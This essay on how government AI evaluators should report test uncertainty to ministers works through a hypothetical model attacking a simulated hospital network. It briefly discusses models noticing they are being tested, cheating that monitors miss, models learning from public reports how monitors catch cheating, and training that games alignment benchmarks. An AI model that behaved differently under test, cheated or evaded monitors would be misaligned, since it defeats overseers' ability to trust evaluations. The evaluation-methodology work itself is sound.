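All these experiments concerned the margin around a number, whereas most doubts about AI evaluations concern the quality of the method. Admitting doubts about quality seems to reduce trust more. In *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making* (2022), people who were told that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted it and relied on it less than people who were told nothing about its quality. A high rating made no clear difference. Readers were right to discount weak evidence, but this means an evaluator that rates its evidence honestly may look worse than a developer that says nothing, which is a good argument for requiring both to rate their evidence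 honestly.

### Officials as readers

Members of the public don't decide whether to restrict an AI model, and officials may read evidence differently. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, studied officials, aid workers and researchers, mainly at workshops of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Each participant spread probabilities over the possible effects of an aid programme, saw new results, and then did it again. An ideal reader would combine the old belief with the new result like this:

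weight on the new result = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of new result)

A reader whose prior belief has a variance of 100 should give 80% of the weight to a precise study with a variance of 25, but only 20% to an imprecise one with a variance of 400. Participants distinguished too little between precise and imprecise results. They also gave more weight to good news than to bad, and their final ranges were 31% narrower than an ideal reader's. The officials were no worse at this than the researchers, although they started out more certain and knew less about the programmes.

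Participants took better account of precision when they saw the sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. "Three of ten attempts" may therefore convey doubt to a minister better than "30%, with an interval of 11% to 60%". Only 162 of 526 eligible workshop attendees took part, and all of them had come to learn about evaluation, so busier officials may well do worse.

Friedman and Zeckhauser had more encouraging results when they described confidence in plain sentences. They gave 223 national security professionals a probability and short statements about the analysts' confidence, then asked about decisions such as whether to raid a compound that might hold hostages. Willingness to delay averaged 4.3 on a seven-point scale when analysts largely agreed and expected to learn little more, and between 5.0 and 5.3 otherwise. The officials clearly considered more than the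 probability, though a survey can't show what they would do in a real crisis.

Admitting doubt could still reduce support for testing, which none of these experiments measured. Briscese and List (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of the Political Economy of Using Field Experiments*, found that policymakers accepted evidence that a widely used programme didn't work but afterwards wanted fewer experiments. The test in that case was sound, so officials who keep hearing that the tests themselves are flawed might be even less willing to fund them.

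### Doubt as an excuse for inaction

An official who would rather not act can always point to the uncertainty. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found caution in people who received numerical probabilities. Such caution is often sensible before a military raid, but with AI, the developer usually releases the model anyway if officials wait.

But uncertainty doesn't favour inaction as a matter of logic. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, argues that governments can choose reasonably without first deciding which theory is true. One of the rules he has studied is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight. Suppose a new model may or may not be able to break into well-defended hospitals. Extra protection for all of them costs £10 million and would prevent £100 million of damage. If ministers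 protect a share *x* of the hospitals, their regret in millions of pounds is

10*x* if the model can't break in

90(1 − *x*) if it can

Doing nothing risks a regret of £90 million, and protecting every hospital risks £10 million. The worst-case regret is smallest when the two expressions are equal, at *x* = 0.9, so ministers following the rule would protect nine hospitals in ten without needing the probability of a break-in. If they had that probability, they could choose better, because full protection is worth its cost on average whenever the chance of a break-in exceeds 10%.

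Evaluators can also make doubt harder to misuse by saying whether more testing would help. President Obama's advisers gave estimates from 60% to 95% for the chance that Osama bin Laden was in the Abbottabad compound. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, Obama waited while analysts had ways to learn more and ordered the raid once they had none left.

### Manufactured doubt

An executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Cigarette companies, and later oil companies, spent decades exaggerating scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. An AI company facing a European fine could do the same by exaggerating the weaknesses that the evaluator reported in its own methods.

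The best reply is that manufactured doubt works by staying vague. A company can say "the science isn't settled" without explaining how far the doubt could move the result. An evaluator that states how much each doubt could change the result, and in which direction, leaves less room for this. EFSA did so with its old figures for BPA consumption, which were so far above the new limit that no plausible correction would change the conclusion. Hiding a weakness is also risky, since the company's lawyers may find it. Manski similarly thinks the Congressional Budget Office should admit its uncertainty before some disgruntled group exposes it.

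This reply fails for doubts that nobody can quantify, and a company will naturally focus on those. The evaluator can then only admit that it cannot quantify them and explain why the decision is still reasonable.

### Officials who want one answer

In a possibly apocryphal story, President Lyndon Johnson told an economist who offered him a forecast with a range, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number." Another economist, Jerry Hausman, told Manski in 1988 that "the client needs a point." Manski replies that most people give sensible probabilities when researchers ask for them, and he sees no reason to expect less of policymakers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence among national security officials.

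Some procedures need a single figure. Manski (2019), in *The lure of incredible certitude*, accepts that false certainty has some appeal in limited contexts, most clearly in accounting. The United States must agree on one population figure for each state to divide seats in Congress. A rule that triggers extra safeguards for dangerous AI models similarly needs a yes-or-no answer.

EFSA's scientists often hear that officials want to know whether a food is safe, not how probable that is, and EFSA has a good answer. According to *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, "safe" already implies an acceptable level of certainty, so the scientists can give an unqualified answer once someone defines that level. Ministers could likewise decide that a model needs safeguards if there is at least a 10% chance that it can defeat a defended network. The evaluator would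 then answer yes or no, and ministers would remain responsible for the 10% threshold.

### Helping developers and attackers

A published account of a test's weaknesses could show a developer how to score well without making its model safer, or show an attacker which abilities nobody has checked. AI adds a further problem. Developers train models on public text, so a model could learn from an evaluator's report what tests look like and how monitors catch cheating.

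This is a good reason to withhold details, but it rarely justifies leaving out the doubt itself. Officials need to know if a test network had no active defenders, and disclosing that gives an attacker nothing useful. An evaluator can report that its monitor misses one in five cases of cheating without publishing examples of what it misses. AISI already withholds its method for the riskiest tasks, and CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private while publishing the scores.

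In a few cases even the existence of a weakness is sensitive, for example if an evaluator has no test for some kind of weapon. The evaluator can then report the weakness to ministers in a classified annex. But secrecy also hides an evaluator's mistakes, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out about the classified American benchmark. Someone outside the evaluator therefore needs access to the annex and the authority to challenge it.

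## What an honest report to policymakers would contain

### What existing standards require

Several standards cover how AI evaluators should run and describe a test, but they give much less guidance on explaining to an official what the result means. The newest is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union completed it in July 2026. It tells evaluators to report standard errors or intervals and to record the exact model version, settings and safeguards. If a model mentions that it may be in a test, they should report this next to the result and discuss how it affects validity.

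The guidance covers only automatically graded tests that evaluators take from someone else. It leaves out tests of agents, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much models help people, so it doesn't apply to AISI's simulated networks, its sabotage scenarios or its study of novices writing virus protocols. It also doesn't cover the interpretation of results. According to AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members of the network had already agreed that evaluators who make claims about the real world should state their uncertainties explicitly, and that policymakers should be able to understand the headline findings. They did not agree on how flexible a report template should be.

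The network built its guidance on an American draft, NIST AI 800-2. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary and, as the title suggests, concern automated benchmarks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter about validity. By the network's account, one of the code's appendices requires evaluations to demonstrate external validity, reproducibility and internal validity (the result reflects the model and not a fault in the set-up). But this requirement applies to the developers who sign the code, not to the public bodies that check them.

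*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to what an official needs. It sets out 28 criteria for how developers should report benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities. Under STREAM, a report must fully satisfy all 28 to be sufficient for independent scrutiny. Developers have to state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how the model's abilities might soon improve, how long staff had to consider the results, and whether anyone notably disagreed. However, the criteria cover only the reporting, so a developer could satisfy them all with a clear account of a bad test.

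In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and have outside experts review the justifications. They list three assumptions about existing models and seven about forecasting future ones, and they want regulators to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. They believe that many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so their rule might halt nearly all work on the most advanced models. As a rule for reporting alone, though, it is easy to follow, because an evaluator can list an assumption and admit that it has no good evidence for it.

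Published results fall far short of this standard. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that combines scattered results into one record, with separate views for researchers and policy readers. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the published record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, the results came from a single party. These figures describe public reporting in general, not government evaluators. Reuel and colleagues also warn that earlier forms and checklists never came into wide use, partly because evaluators had to fill them in by hand.

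None of these documents explains how a government evaluator should turn a test result into advice for a minister. The network's guidance and STREAM also don't require several things that people in other fields have learned to include: a probability for the real-world claim with a separate confidence rating, an estimate of how far each flaw could change the result, the evaluator's record of past errors, and a statement of who could edit the text.

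### The question, the conditions and the result

The report contents proposed below come from the standards above and from other fields, and no evaluator has adopted all of them. To illustrate them, suppose a developer plans to let anyone download Model M from 1 March. A government evaluator gets the model 30 days earlier and tests it on a simulated hospital network. With £80 of computing per attempt, Model M takes over the network in none of 30 attempts. With £400 per attempt, it succeeds in 4 of 30.

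The report should start with the claim and the decision it serves, because the same result can be good enough for one decision and useless for another. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), France's evaluation institute similarly advises evaluators who are short of resources to first establish what decision the work will inform, for whom, and which results would change the next step. Here, ministers must decide before Model M is released whether to spend £10 million on extra protection for hospitals. As before, the protection is worth its cost if the chance of a successful attack is above 10%. The claim to assess is therefore that criminals will use Model M to take over a defended hospital network within three months of its release.

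The report would then describe the test conditions, including the model version, the tools, the budget, the state of the safeguards and the network's defences. Some details may be too sensitive to publish. In another paper that AISI summarises, Canada's institute would let evaluators withhold dangerous datasets and methods of defeating safeguards, as long as they explain clearly what each test was for and how it worked.

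The finding also needs an expiry date, since better tools or cheaper computing could soon make it obsolete. McCaslin and colleagues require developers to forecast how a model's abilities might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if anyone can download it. An expiry date makes such a forecast easier to act on. In this case, nobody should rely on the finding after 1 June without a new test.

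The result itself should come with an interval and a label for the type of interval. For no successes in 30 attempts, the useful figure is a one-sided 95% upper limit, calculated as for Kimi K3's 41 failures:

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

For four successes in 30, Wilson's method gives a two-sided 95% interval of about 5% to 30%. A reader who saw "up to 9.5%" and "5% to 30%" without labels could easily assume that the evaluator had calculated both the same way. The report should also state that both figures describe only this simulated network.

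The difference between no successes and four could still be luck. Under Fisher's exact test, two equal success rates would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time. The evaluator can get better evidence from its logs. Suppose all four successes came after Model M had already spent more than £80. Then the model failed to succeed within the first £80 in all 60 attempts, and the upper limit for the smaller budget falls to

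1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. This calculation assumes that Model M didn't know its budget, since a model that expects to have more to spend may work differently from the start.

Criminals can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts would cost £8,000 and give a 94% chance of at least one success. Even at 5%, the bottom of the interval, the chance is about 64%. Officials may not work this out from the 13% figure, which sounds much safer.

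### The flaws and how far they could move the result

For each known flaw, the report should give the direction of the error and its likely size. The direction tells an official whether the danger is greater or smaller than the test suggests, and the size tells them whether it matters to the decision. For Model M, the list might look like this:

| Flaw or possible flaw | Effect on the result | Likely size |
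|---|---|---|
| No security staff watched the network | Overstates the danger | Three of the four successful attacks set off alarms. If staff had stopped those three, the success rate would be 3%. |
| The evaluator capped the budget | Understates the danger | Raising the budget fivefold took successes from none to four. The effect of raising it further is unknown. |
| Model M mentioned a possible test in 9 of 60 attempts | May understate the danger | Unknown |
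| The model may have cheated | Would overstate the danger | Two reviewers read all four successful attempts in full and found no cheating. |

Where the evaluator can't estimate the size, it should write "unknown" and not "minor", in line with EFSA's rule.

The report also needs a sensitivity analysis, as METR's recent work on Anthropic shows. METR estimated how fast Anthropic was improving its models, using the company's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A reader who saw only the interval would think that 1.1 and 1.4 were practically ruled out. METR judged overall that the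 pace had roughly doubled, but that 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising.

Model M's result depends most on whether attacks that set off alarms count as successes. Excluding them gives 1 success in 30, with a Wilson interval of about 1% to 17%, compared with 5% to 30% when they count. The report should print both versions because neither is simply correct. A security team might miss an alarm, and a criminal might tell the model to be quieter.

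The report should also present the evidence that links the test to real harm. Barnett and Thiergart note that failure on a test is reassuring only if any model capable of the real attack would pass the test. If real hospitals have weak points that the simulated one lacks, Model M's 30 failures on the smaller budget offer little reassurance. When a model succeeds, the report should address whether passing the test is enough to carry out the real attack. The simulation's lack of security staff is a good reason to doubt that it is.

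The evaluator could check the simulation against evidence from outside the test, for example by looking up ten real attacks on hospitals and counting how many followed a route that the simulation includes. If seven did, the simulation covers the routes used in most of those attacks, but not all. When a report combines several tests, the evaluator should rank them by how much they contributed to the conclusion. In a sample paragraph, McCaslin and colleagues call a study of how much a model helps novices "primary" evidence and a multiple-choice test "supporting" evidence.

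### A judgement with a number

The evaluator can't answer the ministers' question from the test result alone. The report should give a likelihood on a defined scale and, in a separate sentence, the analytic confidence and the reasons for it, as Directive 203 requires of American intelligence analysts.

The evaluator can make the number easier to check by splitting the question. Suppose six of its staff each write down, before any discussion, the chance that Model M could take over a hospital network with normal defences. Their answers are 5%, 30%, 40%, 40%, 50% and 60%, with a median of 40%. The national cyber agency puts the chance that criminals would make a serious attempt within three months at 75%. Then

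0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30

A 30% probability is "unlikely" on the British yardstick. The evaluator's confidence is low because it has never tested the model against a network with security staff on duty.

If the evaluator publishes the two parts and the six answers along with the "30%", an outsider who thinks 75% is too high can substitute another figure and see how the result changes. Some readers will probably still object that such figures are only opinions. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. This is a strong argument against publishing "30%" alone, but it is much weaker when the evaluator also publishes the parts and answers.

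The report should also explain what would change the judgement. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state this and to say whether they committed to it in advance. In their invented example, the developer sends AISI and CAISI its thresholds for a higher risk rating before testing begins. For Model M, the calculation follows from the ministers' threshold. The overall chance drops below 10% if the chance of beating a defended network drops below

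0.10 / 0.75 ≈ 0.13

or about 13%. The evaluator could commit to a figure below that if a live security team stopped all of 100 further attempts. At £400 each, those attempts would cost £40,000 in computing, which is very little compared with the £10 million at stake. But the trial would take three weeks and end after the release, so ministers can't simply wait for it.

### Past errors, dissent and the right to edit

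An official who reads "low confidence" will want to know how often the evaluator has been wrong. Barnett and Thiergart note that a track record could justify some trust in forecasts of AI capabilities, but that none existed when they wrote in 2024. They also worry that there may be too few generations of models to build a record before models become dangerous. Even a short record can be useful. If later tests contradicted 3 of the evaluator's 11 similar judgements from the past year, and the model proved more capable than the evaluator had thought each time, the interval for the error rate would be wide, about 10% to 57%. But errors all in one direction would be a mild warning that the current estimate of capability may be too low.

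The record will be more complete if outsiders can report mistakes. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers publish a procedure for challenging the claims in their reports, with a named team, review criteria and a timetable for replies. A government evaluator could do the same.

Dissent belongs in the report whenever it could change the decision. Five of the six assessors gave answers that imply an overall chance of 23% to 45%, well above the ministers' threshold. The sixth assessor's answers imply about 4%, which would make the extra protection a waste of money. Such a disagreement can be reported clearly and briefly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains in one sentence that METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible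 that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Readers also need to know who could have changed the text. METR's publications about Anthropic show how much the terms of review can vary within a few weeks. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it. They disclose this at the top, and add that Anthropic redacted nothing and that METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback without altering any conclusion.

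On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

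Anthropic soon used that right. The estimate that its progress had roughly doubled comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which opens with a statement about redactions. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said the information could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

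These terms protect METR's conclusion, but they don't ensure that readers can check it. Disclosing the redactions shows readers that they largely have to take METR's word for it. Without the disclosure, they would assume that the published evidence was the main evidence. Disclosure is just as useful when little is missing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

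A government evaluator should make the same disclosure about its own government. Ministers, press officers and security agencies may all be able to block, delay or rewrite a report, as the alleged pause on CAISI's publications illustrates. In the report, the evaluator should name everyone who had this power and state whether they used it and whether any conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see. An evaluator that isn't free to disclose this should refuse to put its name to the public version.

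### When the test has failed

Sometimes the main finding should be that the evaluator could not measure the ability. METR came close to reporting this for GPT-5.6 Sol when it published three very different time horizons and endorsed none of them. A government evaluator may find this harder because its minister has been promised an answer. But if the reporting form has space only for a score, someone will fill it in, and officials will treat the least reliable score as if it were as good as the others.

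This headline may be needed most often for the gravest risk, which is that increasingly powerful models might try to undermine human control. Cotra argues that no settled methods exist for measuring whether they might. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them.

Evaluators could also use the headline "could not be measured" to avoid difficult judgements. To prevent this, they should still explain what went wrong, give whatever likelihood the other evidence supports, and say what a working test would need. They should also tell officials that the headline is not a sign of safety.

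### Half a page for the minister

Most officials will read only the summary, so it should include every caveat that could change the decision if the problem turned out to be as serious as it plausibly might be. Those caveats should also appear in every shorter version that the evaluator or its minister publishes.

A recent company report shows what happens without such a rule. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public sentence may well be true, but a reader would not guess how close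 the estimate was to two or that Anthropic had doubts about it.

The same thing could easily happen to Model M. This version of the summary contains no false statement:

> We tested Model M on a simulated hospital network. At the standard computing budget, it failed in all 30 attempts to take over the network. With a much larger budget, it occasionally succeeded. These were controlled tests, and real-world performance may differ. We found no evidence that Model M can take over a defended hospital network.

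Most ministers would conclude from this that they can save the £10 million. An honest version of about half a page could read as follows:

> This summary is for ministers deciding whether to fund extra protection for hospitals before Model M's release on 1 March. We judge it unlikely (25–35%) that criminals will use Model M to take over a defended hospital network within three months of its release, but this is well above the 10% at which the extra protection is worth its cost. We have low confidence in this judgement because we have not tested Model M against a network with security staff on duty. Model M took over our simulated hospital network in 4 of 30 attempts with a computing budget of £400 each (95% interval: 5% to 30%), and in none of 30 attempts with £80 each. It might succeed more often with a larger budget and less often against security staff, since three of the four successful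 attacks set off alarms. Five of our six assessors put the chance of a successful attack at 23% to 45%. The sixth, who expects security staff to stop nearly every attack, put it at 4%, which would not justify the spending. A trial with a live security team could settle this disagreement but would end after the release. Later tests contradicted 3 of our 11 similar judgements last year, and each time we had underestimated the model. The developer could remove confidential information from this summary but removed none, and ministers could not change it. This finding is valid only until 1 June.

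The misleading version calls the smaller budget "standard", although criminals can spend what they like. "Occasionally" conceals a success rate of 13%. "May differ" doesn't give the direction of the difference, and the last sentence is true only because nobody tested a defended network. The honest version also gives the number next to "unlikely", because without it a minister could take the word as a reason to do nothing, even though the estimate is three times the threshold for acting.

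The honest summary still leaves a lot out. It doesn't mention that Model M sometimes suspected it was being tested, because this could only mean that the danger is greater, and the 30% estimate already supports paying for protection. It also omits the check for cheating, because the reviewers found none. Both belong in the full report. If the estimate had been 8%, the model's suspicions could have changed the decision, so the rule would have kept them in the summary.

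### What it would cost

The table shows which elements are new proposals and roughly how much work each would add. The times are guesses for an evaluator that already keeps good logs and a list of flaws for each of its regular tests.

| Element | In the standards above? | Extra work per report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Yes | Half a day |
| Test conditions and expiry date | Conditions yes, expiry date proposed here | Half a day |
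| Result with type of interval | Yes | An hour |
| Each flaw with direction and size | Proposed here | Three days |
| Sensitivity analysis | Partly | Two days, plus computing for extra attempts |
| Evidence linking the test to harm | Partly | One day |
| Likelihood and confidence | Proposed here | Two days |
| What would change the judgement | Yes | Half a day |
| Past errors | Proposed here | Half a day, after several weeks to compile the first record |
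| Dissent | Yes | Half a day |
| Who could edit the text | Proposed here, following METR | An hour |
| "Could not be measured" as a headline | Proposed here | None |
| Summary that keeps every decisive caveat | Proposed here | One day |

The total is about 12 working days, or four days for a team of three. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff more than 11 weeks, or nearly 140 working days. Another 12 days would have increased that by less than a tenth.

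Time is the harder constraint, especially with only 30 days of early access, but evaluators can do much of the writing before the model arrives. The network already considers it best practice to agree on the experiments and draft the report of results before testing begins. At that stage, the evaluator could write down the claim, the decision, the conditions, the known flaws and the results that would change its judgement. This would also make it harder to adjust the standard of evidence after seeing the score.

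An evaluator with only two days should keep the result and its interval, the two or three flaws that could change the decision, a likelihood with a confidence rating, any serious dissent, and the statement about who could edit the text. It can shorten the sensitivity analysis to the one choice that changes the result most. It should set an earlier expiry date, because a hurried finding is more likely to need correcting.
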